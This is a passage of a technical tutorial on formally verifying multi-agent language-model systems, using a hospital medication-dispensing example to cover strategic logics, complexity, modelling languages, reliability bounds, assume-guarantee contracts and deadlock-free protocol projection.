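The first pass keeps "waiting", because H can wait there and the game stays in that state whatever D does. It removes "approved", because D can try the cabinet there, and the next state is then "dispensing" whether H waits or withdraws. It keeps "refused", which leads only to itself. A second pass removes nothing, because H can still wait in "waiting" and "refused" never changes. The formula is therefore true only in "waiting" and "refused".

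So H can block the order until it is approved, but not afterwards. If a withdrawal took priority when H and D move at the same time, the first pass would remove nothing and H could block even an approved order. Without the lock, D could open the cabinet in "waiting" too, and the formula would be true only in "refused". The English sentence "the pharmacist can stop an order" does not specify which of these designs the hospital wants.

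The corresponding liveness question is whether D can guarantee that it eventually dispenses, ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F dispense. It cannot do so from "waiting", since H may wait for ever. Alur and colleagues treat a similar case, in which a train asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The train cannot guarantee entry unless the controller meets a strong fairness condition: if it faces a request infinitely often, it must grant one infinitely often. The train can then get in by continuing to ask. This assumption would be wrong for the hospital model, because it would mean that the pharmacist eventually approves any order resubmitted often enough. It is safer to assume only that H eventually approves or refuses.

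### Combining goals and naming strategies

In ATL a single temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. ATL\* allows any LTL formula there, so the hospital can ask for two requirements at once:

⟨⟨H, D⟩⟩(((¬dispense) W approve) ∧ G(ordered → F(dispensed ∨ refused)))

This requires a single pair of strategies that achieves both. If the engineers checked the requirements separately, H and D could satisfy the approval requirement by doing nothing and the completion requirement by dispensing everything. ATL\* can also express the realisability check that FRET ran on the dressing robot's requirements. As Alur and colleagues show, an LTL requirement ψ is realisable if ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ is true in a model whose environment can do anything.

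ATL\* has no names for strategies, so a formula cannot refer to the same strategy in two situations. Strategy logic adds the names. In the version that Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, introduced, a formula first quantifies over strategies and then assigns them to agents. With ∃ for "there is a strategy" and ∀ for "for every strategy", the formula

∃x ∃y ∀z (P, x)(C, y)(D, z) G ¬fail

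means that P and C have strategies that prevent failure whatever D does. ATL can express this too. But strategy logic can also assign the same *x* to both P and C, which might suit two agents that run the same language model with the same instructions, as far as such agents really do behave alike.

Another use is to state a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can reach its goal by changing only its own strategy if it does not reach it already. Let P and C be the only agents, with ψ_P and ψ_C as their goals:

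∃x ∃y ∀x′ ∀y′ {[(P, x′)(C, y)ψ_P → (P, x)(C, y)ψ_P] ∧ [(P, x)(C, y′)ψ_C → (P, x)(C, y)ψ_C]}

The first half of the formula means that if P could reach its goal by switching from *x* to some *x′* while C kept to *y*, then P already reaches it with *x*. The second half is the same condition for C. The strategy *y* has to appear on both sides of the first arrow. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, describe such reuse as critical for expressing Nash equilibria.

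This formula is useful when the hospital owns P and a supplier with its own goals owns C. A hospital that owns all its agents has little need for the formula, because the hospital can change any agent that misbehaves.

### What each step costs

Let *m* be the number of transitions in the model and ℓ the length of the formula. If the model lists every state, and players in ATL and beyond see the whole state, the worst-case costs of model checking are:

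| Logic | Cost |
|---|---|
| CTL | Proportional to *m* × ℓ |
| PCTL | Polynomial in the size of the model |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete: proportional to *m*, but exponential in ℓ |
| ATL | PTIME-complete: proportional to *m* × ℓ |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic with one goal at a time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full strategy logic | Non-elementary |

"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. PTIME problems can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, though the known algorithms for the hardest ones take exponential time. A 2EXPTIME problem can take around 2^(2^*n*) steps for an input of size *n*, which is about four billion for *n* = 5 and a 309-digit number for *n* = 10. "Non-elementary" means that no stack of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Stating a Nash equilibrium takes a Boolean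 combination of goals, and Mogavero and colleagues could only place the complexity of the fragment that allows such combinations between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary.

For LTL, ATL\* and strategy logic, checking time grows explosively with the size of the formula. For a fixed formula it is polynomial in the size of the model, and the hospital's formulas are short. ATL has the same bound as CTL, but its *m* counts every combination of the players' moves. With three moves each, four players give 81 transitions from every state, and seven give 2,187.

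The table also makes model checking look easier than it is, because engineers describe real systems with variables instead of listing their states. With *n* yes-or-no variables, a system can have up to 2^*n* states. Five such variables for each of ten orders already allow more than 10^15 states. Model-checking tools try to contain this growth, known as state explosion. Measured against the length of the description, model checking is PSPACE-complete for both CTL and LTL, so CTL loses its advantage. For ATL, the complexity rises from PTIME-complete to EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed is exponential in that length.

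### Limited sight and full memory

So far we have assumed that the players in ATL see the whole state. Real agents do not, so a realistic strategy has to be uniform, meaning that it chooses the same move whenever the player has the same evidence. That evidence includes everything the player has observed since the start if it has perfect recall, but only what it observes now if it is memoryless.

ATL model checking is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall. Alur and colleagues announced this result, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

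They show how to turn any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, into a three-player game. In this game, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts.

1. Player 3 decides which cell of the tape, or which gap between cells, the run will represent. All these possible runs side by side represent the whole tape, and later steps represent later moments of the computation.
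2. Players 1 and 2 each observe a single fact, and not the same one. Player 1 cannot tell some runs from a neighbouring run on one side, and player 2 cannot tell them from the neighbour on the other side.
3. A player must make the same move in runs that look the same to it. Its move for one cell therefore carries over to the gap next to it, and the other player's move carries it on to the next cell. In this way the machine's reading head can pass along the tape.
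4. Any move that does not match the machine's rules leads to an error state, where `ok` is false.

Players 1 and 2 can keep `ok` true for ever only by simulating the machine correctly for ever, which is impossible if the machine halts. A program that could check this formula in every game could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

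The proof relies on two cooperating players who each see something the other doesn't. For a single player, Alur and colleagues proved the problem EXPTIME-complete in turn-based games. In a turn-based model, the hospital could therefore check whether H alone can block dispensing, even if H has a limited view and full memory. There may be no procedure for checking what C and D can achieve together.

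It helps if one of them sees everything the other sees. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that known decidability results for games with such hierarchical observation carry over to ATL\*. C and D would meet this condition if C could see all of D's messages and stock levels. If only P reads the notes and only D sees the stock, P and D would not meet it.

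### Ways round the problem

The usual remedy is to consider only memoryless strategies. There are finitely many of these, so a program can in principle try them all. If an agent needs to remember something, such as whether it has already sent a reminder, the engineers can add that fact to its observable state.

Limited sight also raises the question of whether a player must know that its strategy will work. Suppose H's screen has two buttons, and a hidden mode determines which one blocks the cabinet. One of the buttons works in each mode, so H has a successful strategy in what He and colleagues call the objective sense. But H has no successful strategy in the subjective sense, which requires a single strategy that works in every state H considers possible. A hospital that relies on H to stop a dangerous order should use the subjective reading.

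Their results give the cost of both readings for memoryless strategies:

| Question | States listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, objective | P | PSPACE |
| One step ahead, subjective | Between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ |
| ATL, either reading | Δ₂ᴾ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ |
| ATL\*, either reading | PSPACE | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it can get answers to NP problems on demand. NEXP and Pᴺᴱˣᴾ are the corresponding classes when the checking takes exponential time. AEXP(poly) contains the problems solvable by an exponential-time search that alternates between "there is" and "for every" a polynomial number of times.

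The jump occurs because a compact description can represent exponentially many states, and even a memoryless strategy must then list a move for exponentially many observations. He and colleagues also correct an earlier classification, which had placed ATL and ATL\* for compact descriptions in NEXP. The one-step rows are the most relevant to the hospital. Even deciding whether H knows which button to press now is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding ATL\* questions in general.

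Restricting memory can also give a misleading "no", because a player with a better memory might succeed. For a formula with a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and no negation in front of it, engineers can approximate the answer from both sides:

- If the group cannot succeed even when its members see the whole state, it cannot succeed with limited sight.
- If the group has a memoryless uniform strategy that works, it can succeed with perfect recall too, since it may ignore what it remembers.

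Sometimes neither check settles the matter, and then the answer remains unknown.

Finite traces reduce the computation in a different way. If a trace covers one shift, F means "before the shift ends", and the completion requirement becomes that no order is left over at the end. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for ATL\* that handles both finite and infinite traces. For finite traces, it converts the goal into an automaton that reads them, combines this with the game, and removes losing states much as in the hand calculation above. The worst case is still 2EXPTIME-complete, but finite traces were substantially faster to check in the paper's experiments. The model checker assumes that players see the whole state. For players who see only part of it, fixing a maximum length for every run also restores decidability, because it leaves only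 finitely many histories.

A strategy can also be too complicated for anyone to follow. Natural strategies are short ordered lists of rules, such as "if there is a clash, refuse; if the blood test is missing, wait; otherwise approve", with a limit *k* on their total complexity. They seem a better description of what a pharmacist can do than a function over all possible histories.

Even so, there are a great many of these strategies. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the number of memoryless strategies that grows as *s*^(*k*²) × *a*^*k*, where *s* is the number of symbols available for conditions and *a* the number of moves. For ten symbols and three moves, that is 90,000 at *k* = 2 and 27 billion at *k* = 3. They therefore had a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose strategies and a model checker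 accept or reject them, and reached 92% accuracy on a benchmark they built from 4,211 games. The checker rejects any wrong strategy, but failing to find a correct one does not prove that none exists. The games had at most 50 states, whereas the seven-agent coordination task that Xia and colleagues checked had 2.1 million.

### Matching requirements to logics

LTL is enough for the hospital's three original requirements. The table gives the weakest suitable logic for these and for the other kinds of requirement, and also lists CTL where it would work equally well. The table omits obligations and permissions because they need operators that none of these logics has.

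| Kind of requirement | Weakest logic | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Something never happens | LTL or CTL | G ¬(P_writing ∧ D_writing) |
| One event must come before another | LTL or CTL | (¬dispense) W approve |
| Something eventually happens | LTL or CTL | G(ordered → F(dispensed ∨ refused)) |
| Something holds for good from some point on | LTL | FG ¬amended |
| Something remains possible | CTL | AG((ordered ∧ ¬clash) → EF dispensed) |
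| A measured quantity returns to its range in time | STL | G(temp > 8 → F[0,10] temp ≤ 8) |
| Something happens with at least a given probability | PCTL | Pr≥0.99[F≤60 alerted] |
| An agent acts only on sufficient evidence | LTL with knowledge | G(dispense → K_D approved) |
| An agent or group can guarantee one temporal goal | ATL | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬dispense |
| A group can guarantee several temporal goals together | ATL\* | ⟨⟨H, D⟩⟩(approval ∧ completion) |
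| No agent gains by changing its strategy alone | Strategy logic | Nash equilibrium between P and C |

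## Describing agents whose decisions cannot be predicted

Engineers can check a formula only against a model of the system. Before the hospital can show that D never dispenses an unapproved order, its engineers have to describe what the agents and their surroundings can do. Most of this is ordinary software and easy to describe, but the step where a language model reads text and decides what to do is difficult.

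### What the model has to contain

Every proposition in a formula needs something in the model that makes it true or false. One example is the goal that no patient receives a dangerous medicine that H has not reviewed. If the model records only C's mark for each order, "dangerous" can only mean "marked high-risk", and C can never be wrong in the model. The model therefore needs one variable for the order's actual risk and another for C's mark.

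The engineers also decide how much happens in one step. If the real software checks and claims the patient record in two steps, a model in which an agent does both in one would not show the race between P and D.

A model can leave out a great deal. C may explain a clash in three paragraphs, but the model needs only its verdict. When engineers simplify, they aim for an *over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. If an LTL formula holds on all of the model's traces, it also holds on all of the system's. But a counterexample may be a false alarm, because the real system might never produce that trace. The guarantee also does not extend to the CTL formula EF dispensed, because the only traces in which D dispenses may be ones that the real system cannot produce.

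### Agent C in four languages

Here is C as a state machine in the language of PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities:

```
module AgentC
  // 0 idle, 1 checking, 2 routine, 3 high-risk, 4 blocked
  c : [0..4] init 0;
  [order] c=0 -> (c'=1);
  []      c=1 -> (c'=2);
  []      c=1 -> (c'=3);
  []      c=1 -> (c'=4);
  [to_D]  c=2 -> (c'=0);
  [to_H]  c=3 -> (c'=0);
  [to_P]  c=4 -> (c'=0);
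endmodule
```

Each line after the declaration of `c` is a guarded command. The condition before the arrow is the guard, and `c'` is the value of `c` after the step. When C is idle, it can take an order and start checking it. It then marks the order as routine, high-risk or blocked, and sends it to D, H or P respectively. Modules that share a label in square brackets take the labelled step together, so C can send an order to D only when D's module is ready to receive it. The language is based on *reactive modules*, an older formalism, as *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) notes.

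Leslie Lamport's TLA+ describes a system by its variables and a formula relating their values before and after each step. Many engineers instead write in PlusCal, which looks more like a program and translates into TLA+. They write one process per agent and divide it with labels. Everything between two labels happens in a single step, so the position of a label can decide whether the model contains a race. Xia and colleagues used PlusCal for their agents' protocols. Their models record each agent's place in its process, the messages waiting in each channel and the holder of each lock. They limited the length of every message queue to keep the number of states finite, and the checker reported any overflow as a violation.

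Event-B is designed for proof, so it can cover any number of orders at once. A model consists of events, each with a guard and an action, and the engineer proves that every event preserves a chosen invariant. The approval requirement could be the invariant

dispensed ∩ high_risk ⊆ approved

where each name stands for a set of orders. D's dispensing event preserves it if the guard requires that a high-risk order already be in `approved`. But the proof fails for the event in which C marks an order as high-risk, because C might do so after D has dispensed it. The engineers then have to forbid late marking or change the requirement. Event-B also supports refinement, in which they start with a very simple model and add the agents and messages in stages, proving each time that the new version does nothing the previous one ruled out.

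MCMAS, a model checker from Imperial College London, represents a multi-agent system as an *interpreted system*. Each agent has a set of local states, a list of the actions it may take in each, and a rule for how its state changes once all the agents have acted. Agent D cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if its local state is the same in both, so MCMAS can evaluate K_D `approved` (D knows that `approved` is true) without any further description of what D sees.

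| Language | Building block | How an unpredictable choice appears | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ with PlusCal | One process per agent | `either … or` | Messages, locks and the order of steps |
| Event-B | Events with guards | Several events possible at once | Proofs for any number of orders |
| PRISM | Modules of guarded commands | Several commands with the same guard | Probabilities |
| MCMAS | Agents with local states | Several actions allowed in one state | Knowledge and ability |

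### Programs with beliefs and goals

Engineers can verify an agent's decisions directly if they wrote those decisions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program consists of plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's current beliefs, and a series of actions. For example, when an order arrives, one of C's plans might be to refuse the order if C believes the dose is above the limit.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified such programs for a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a professional driver leads and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. Before agreeing, the leader has the vehicle behind the chosen place open a gap of about 17 metres. The joining driver then changes lane manually, and automatic speed control closes the distance to the vehicle ahead.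 Automatic steering takes over once that distance is less than 20 metres.

No single tool could check both the code that drives the vehicles and the timing of the whole manoeuvre, so the verification used two models.

| | Agent model | Timing model |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The actual program of one following vehicle | A leader and three followers, each reduced to its messages and commands |
| Surroundings | Any combination of incoming messages and perceptions | Estimated durations, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change |
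| Tool | AJPF | Uppaal |
| A verified property | A vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lane | Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
| Time to check | About 12 hours | Under 3 seconds |

The agent model over-approximates the system's behavior because it allows messages to arrive after any delay. The timing model leaves out beliefs, which have no effect on timing once the agents' messages and commands are fixed. Kamali and colleagues proved that the results from the two models together hold for the whole system, provided that no single requirement combines beliefs with timing, as in "within five seconds the vehicle believes it has permission".

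The result has limits that would also matter in a hospital. The verified property concerns the vehicle's belief, so a vehicle that wrongly believes it has permission may still change lane. The researchers built the timing model by hand, though they checked that its untimed behaviour matched that of the agent code. They also left out the procedures for handling communication delays, because AJPF failed to verify any property when these were included. Verifying one agent with a handful of inputs took twelve hours, which was already near the tool's limit.

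D would suit this approach, or could be a conventional program, because it only has to look up an approval and open a cabinet. C is harder because nobody could write plans for everything that might appear in a patient's notes, which is why the hospital uses a language model for it.

### Exploring every output

In the PRISM module for C, three commands have the guard `c=1` and nothing determines which one C takes, so a model checker explores all three for every order. The module treats the language model as an opaque action, and the result holds whatever the language model decides. Xia and colleagues' protocols use PlusCal's `either … or` for the same purpose. If an agent may approve or ask for revisions, the checker follows both branches under every possible timing of the other agents, even if the language model would almost always approve.

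This is an over-approximation only if the list of outputs is complete. A language model can also return a fourth verdict, an unreadable one, or nothing. The hospital can wrap C in a small program that accepts the three verdicts and treats anything else, including no answer within a minute, as "blocked". Without this program, the formal model must include a branch in which C never answers, which violates the completion requirement.

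With the cabinet lock in place, the approval requirement holds in every branch. The goal about dangerous medicines still fails when C marks a dangerous order as routine, and this counterexample could occur in practice. Rearranging the messages cannot make C's judgement correct, so the hospital has to either stop relying on that judgement or accept some probability of error. To stop relying on it, the hospital could take the high-risk mark from a fixed list of medicines or send every order to H.

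The treatment also assumes that the agent makes choices only where the model has a branch. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified process into its prompt, and a monitor rejected messages on channels outside the protocol. Even so, 8.8% of the monitored runs deadlocked, because agents took steps in the wrong order and the monitor did not check for this. It is safer to have conventional software carry out the steps and call the language model only for the verdict.

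*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that explores only the actions a language model chooses. The tool converts a state into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and adds the states that can follow from that action. It repeats this for each new state and then passes the finished model to Storm, another probabilistic model checker. Leaving out the other actions makes the model much smaller, but the model is accurate only if the language model would give the same answer each time it meets the same state. The method also needs a finite list of states, such as the positions on a small grid or the levels on a fuel gauge, which rules out inputs like a patient's notes.

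### Measured probabilities

If the hospital has measured how often C misses a dangerous order, it can put the figure into the model. For dangerous orders, one command replaces the three open choices:

```
[] c=1 & dangerous -> 0.001:(c'=2) + 0.999:(c'=3);
```

C now marks a dangerous order as routine with probability 0.001 and as high-risk otherwise. The engineers can leave C's choices open for all other orders, since PRISM allows both probabilistic and open choices in one model.

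A figure of 0.001 could come from a test in which C marks 3,000 dangerous orders without a single miss. Let *p* be the probability of a miss. If the runs are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, which gives 0.001. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.0016.

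Even with a miss rate of 0.001, a hospital with 50 dangerous orders a day would miss one about every 20 days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the testing time for aircraft software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

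The calculation also depends on how the hospital chooses its tests. Running 30 orders 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but shows little about any other order. The tests have to resemble the orders that C will receive, and the testers have to be able to recognise a miss. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same 3/*n* rule for clinical trials, whether "none seen" counts as evidence depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

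The bound applies only to the version of C that the hospital tested. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that earlier runs contain no information about the repair. He describes the conservative approach as treating the repaired program as new and counting only its failure-free running since the repair. The same reasoning applies to a new sentence in C's prompt or a new version of its language model. The new C may well be better, but the 3,000 runs are not evidence of that, so the count restarts at zero. Moving C to a children's ward would also invalidate the bound, because the orders would be different. Results from exploring every output remain valid after all of these changes as long as the list of permitted outputs stays the same.

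Researchers model behaviour over many steps by fitting a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. *ProbGuard* (2025) samples an agent's traces and reduces each step to the facts used in the safety property. Engineers choose ε and δ, and the method guarantees that the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

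*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) groups similar steps into *m* states and estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*c*ᵢ + *m* + 2)

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of such moves in the traces and *c*ᵢ is the number of times the agent left state *i*. The added 1 keeps an unseen move from getting probability zero. With four states and 100 departures, an unseen move gets 1/106, or about 0.9%.

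Agents keep a conversation history, so their next step may well depend on more than the current state. The method therefore tests whether adding the previous state improves the fit enough to matter. On seven sets of controlled traces, the fitted chains' predictions of the probability of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 0.053. That accuracy is encouraging for a reliability estimate but far too coarse to support a miss rate of 0.001. Validation on raw traces from two well-known agent benchmarks is still to come.

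### A contract for each agent

Checking all the agents in one model soon takes a lot of computation, and changing any agent means checking them all again. An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies one agent separately by stating what that agent may rely on and what it must do in return.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define a contract as a triple (V, A, G). V is a set of propositions, A is the set of traces that satisfy the assumptions, and G is the set that satisfy the guarantees. If ⟦M⟧ is the set of traces that the agent can produce, the agent fulfils the contract when

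⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where Ā contains every trace outside A. In their example, an agent that issues refunds may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and it must keep each refund within the authorised limit.

For D and a high-risk order, an engineer might begin with the assumption G(recorded → approved) and the guarantee G(dispense → approved). The assumption means that the approval record never shows an approval that H did not give. This contract is dangerous because, by definition, D has no obligations on any trace where the assumption fails. One false entry in the record would therefore allow D to dispense without checking the record.

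It is better to state the guarantee in terms of what D can see, because D can then meet it without relying on anyone. In the improved contract, `decided` means that the record shows H's approval or refusal:

| D may assume | D must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | G(dispense → recorded) |
| G(received → F decided) | G(received → F(dispensed ∨ refused)) |

A separate contract for the screen on which H approves orders guarantees that the record is accurate. D's first guarantee and the screen's guarantee, G(recorded → approved), together imply the approval requirement, G(dispense → approved). If D dispenses an unapproved order, the trace will show which of the two contracts failed. The hospital can also replace the language model in C without rewriting either contract.

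Agents often rely on each other, which makes reasoning about their behavior circular. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations. This can be sound for safety properties because every violation has a first moment. All the assumptions held until then, so an earlier failure by another agent cannot explain the first broken obligation. The argument requires that each agent's obligation at one step depend only on what the others did earlier.

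Circular reasoning about contracts fails for liveness properties. Suppose C must eventually send an order if D eventually reserves the stock, and D must eventually reserve the stock if C eventually sends the order. If neither acts, both have fulfilled their contracts. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* avoids this problem because its obligations are all safety formulas.

Some contracts for language-model agents are much simpler. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives each agent a role name and lists of required inputs and expected outputs. With such a contract, the hospital could check that C received an order and produced a verdict, but not that D waited for approval.

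An agent can fail to fulfil its contract. Even if a contract required C to mark every dangerous order as high-risk, the hospital would still need to measure how often C misses one or have a safeguard outside C.

### Thirty general properties

Some requirements are common to most systems in which one agent divides up work for others. In October 2025, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, published 16 properties for a "host agent", which receives a request, splits it into sub-tasks and assigns them to other agents or tools. Another 14 govern the life of a single sub-task, from its creation to its completion, cancellation or final error. All 30 have formulas in temporal logic. In words, three of them are:

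- every user request eventually receives a response;
- the host starts a sub-task only after every sub-task it depends on has finished;
- a sub-task can become "completed" only if it was in progress immediately before.

The language model is opaque here too. One property requires it to produce a plan eventually, but no property sets a standard for the plan's quality.

Allegrini and colleagues also explain, based on the design alone, which properties should protect against attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a request. They do not report running a model checker or applying the properties to a working system. They assume that the module that vets outside agents works correctly, and they leave deriving models from real code to future work.

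A few properties need revision before the hospital could use them. One requires that every call to another agent eventually receive a response. The host can guarantee this only if a time-out counts as a response. Otherwise the property is an assumption about the other agent and belongs on the left-hand side of a contract.

Two of the host's properties also conflict. One requires the host to eventually start every sub-task in a plan, and the other requires it to wait for earlier sub-tasks to finish. Suppose the plan has C check an order before D dispenses it, and C's check ends in an error, which the sub-task properties make permanent. The host must eventually start D's sub-task, but it must also wait for a check that will never finish. The hospital could fix the first property by requiring the host to start each sub-task unless an earlier one ends in error or someone cancels it.

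## Specifying how agents communicate and share resources

A multi-agent system can deadlock even when every agent keeps to its own contract, because each may be waiting for another. The common standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting them to one another, do not prevent this. Albayaydh and Zhao point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) that both cover how messages travel and how agents find each other, but neither ensures that an exchange ends well. The hospital therefore has to write its own rules for which agent sends what to which, and when.

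### Separate programs or one global protocol

Suppose one team writes C's program and another writes H's procedure for high-risk orders.

| Step | C's program | H's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the order to H | Receive the order |
| 2 | Wait for H's answer | Wait for C's report on clashes |
| 3 | Send H a report that includes the answer | Decide, and send the answer to C |

C's team wants the report to be a complete record, and H's team doesn't want a pharmacist to decide without a report. Both wishes are reasonable, but after step 1 C waits for H and H waits for C. This deadlock would occur whichever language model C used.

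The engineers could keep the separate programs and check whether they are compatible. This bottom-up approach suits agents that already exist, such as one bought from a supplier. Alternatively, they could write one global protocol for the whole exchange and derive each agent's program from it, a step called projection. This requires authority over all the agents, which the hospital has.

Here is a global protocol for high-risk orders. The notation follows ZipperGen, a Python tool that Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*.

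```
msg P(order) -> C(order)
act C : report = check(order)
msg C(order, report) -> H(order, report)
act H : approved = decide(order, report)
if approved@H then {
  msg H(order) -> D(order)
  act D : done = dispense(order)
} else {
  msg H(report) -> P(report)
}
```

A `msg` line covers both the sending and the receiving of a message, so nobody can write a wait without the message that ends it. The two teams' deadlock has no equivalent here, because the report would have to come both before and after H's answer. Projection gives each participant its own part:

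- P sends the order to C and waits to hear what H decided. After a refusal, it receives the report.
- C receives the order, checks it, and sends H the order and the report.
- H receives both, decides, tells P and D the decision, and sends the order to D or the report to P.
- D waits to hear what H decided. After an approval, it receives the order and dispenses.

### ZipperGen and message sequence charts

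A message sequence chart is a standard diagram of one run of a protocol. Each participant has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines represent messages. Mathematically, the chart gives each participant a sequence of events. Every receipt must match a sending, and following the lines and arrows must never lead from an event back to itself. The two teams' version breaks the last condition because H's answer and C's report each come before the other.

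A ZipperGen workflow describes a set of such charts, one for each possible run. The whole grammar has six constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ε` | Do nothing |
| `msg A(x) -> B(y)` | A sends *x*, and B stores it as *y* |
| `act A : y = f(x)` | A carries out *f*, which may be a language-model call, a tool call or a human decision |
| `P1 ; P2` | *P1* followed by *P2* |
| `if c@B then P1 else P2` | B alone evaluates *c* and picks the branch |
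| `while c@B do P1 exit P2` | B alone decides whether to repeat *P1* or go on to *P2* |

Every branch and loop has a named owner. In the hospital's protocol, `approved@H` makes H the owner of the decision, so C cannot act on its own judgment of whether H approved.

The other agents still have to learn what the owner chose. D receives an order only after an approval, so it would otherwise wait forever after a refusal. Projection therefore adds control messages, which the workflow's author does not write. The owner sends one to every other agent that has a line in either branch, even if that agent has nothing to do in the branch taken. Here H sends them to P and D, but C needs none because its work is over.

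Bollig and colleagues use a small example to show that control messages are unavoidable. Agent A tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and agent B must take one step for each toss. B cannot see the coin and the workflow contains no ordinary messages, so B can learn when to stop only from a control message.

Their main results are theorems, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean 4. One theorem is that the derived programs produce the same finished runs as the global workflow, apart from the control messages. Another is that the derived programs are free of deadlock:

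for every partial run *M* there is a complete run *M′* such that each agent's steps in *M* are the opening steps of its part in *M′*.

The proof is difficult because agents move through a workflow at different speeds. P may have started on a later part while D is still waiting for a message in an earlier part. The central lemma shows that the slower agents can always finish the earlier part consistently with what the faster ones have already done.

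The theorem does not establish the completion requirement, because it shows only that the system can finish, not that it will. It covers only runs that end, and assumes that every loop stops and every action returns. If H goes home without deciding, the patient gets no medicine, but the system is not in deadlock by this definition because a decision would still let it continue. Bollig and colleagues leave time-outs for language-model calls to future work.

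It also does not guarantee that the agents act correctly. In one experiment, language models wrote ZipperGen workflows for an arithmetic problem with a special rule for division by zero. GPT-4.1, an older model, wrote ten workflows that all passed ZipperGen's checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but only six gave the correct answer. The other four applied the rule only to the division rather than to the whole expression, so they returned −10 instead of 0.

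### Putting dispensing after approval

The order of the lines in a workflow can mislead its author. This version seems to put H's decision before dispensing:

```
msg C(order) -> H(order)
act H : approved = decide(order)
msg C(order) -> D(order)
act D : done = dispense(order)
```

But C can send the order to D as soon as it has sent it to H, and D can dispense while H is still reading. One line has to wait for an earlier one only if the same agent carries out both or a chain of messages connects them. Bollig and colleagues' introductory example deliberately allows this kind of overlap. Another agent may carry out the plan during a human review, and the reviewer's criticism affects only the final summary.

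The hospital's full protocol has the necessary chain: H decides and sends the order, then D receives it and dispenses. Projection preserves this sequence, so D's derived program cannot dispense a high-risk order before H has decided, whatever the language models produce. The guarantee extends to the medicine itself only if nothing except that program can open the cabinet.

Sending the order through H also makes clear which version H approved. If P changes 5 mg to 10 mg after H has approved, D still holds the 5 mg order that came from H. P has to restart the workflow to order 10 mg.

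### Session types and Concordat

Multiparty session types are an older way to derive each participant's specification from a specification of the whole system. A global type lists the messages participants exchange, but not the work they do in between. Projection turns it into a local type for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type. If all the programs pass, no participant receives a message it cannot handle, and no deadlock occurs. Some global types also guarantee liveness, meaning that every message eventually arrives and every participant waiting for a message eventually receives one.

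Projection can fail when an agent doesn't know which branch another agent chose, because it must behave consistently in both until it finds out. In the hospital's protocol, D would receive an order in one branch and nothing in the other, so a standard projection would reject the protocol. The author would have to add a message telling D about a refusal and another telling P about an approval. ZipperGen adds equivalent messages automatically, which is easier for the author but may produce more messages than a careful author would write.

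The guarantee also depends on the projection algorithm. Several published papers contain flawed proofs. *What Is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) sets out general conditions for a correct projection, and proves that eight known algorithms meet them and that four others are incorrect. Anyone who uses session types for a safety argument should check which algorithm their tool uses.

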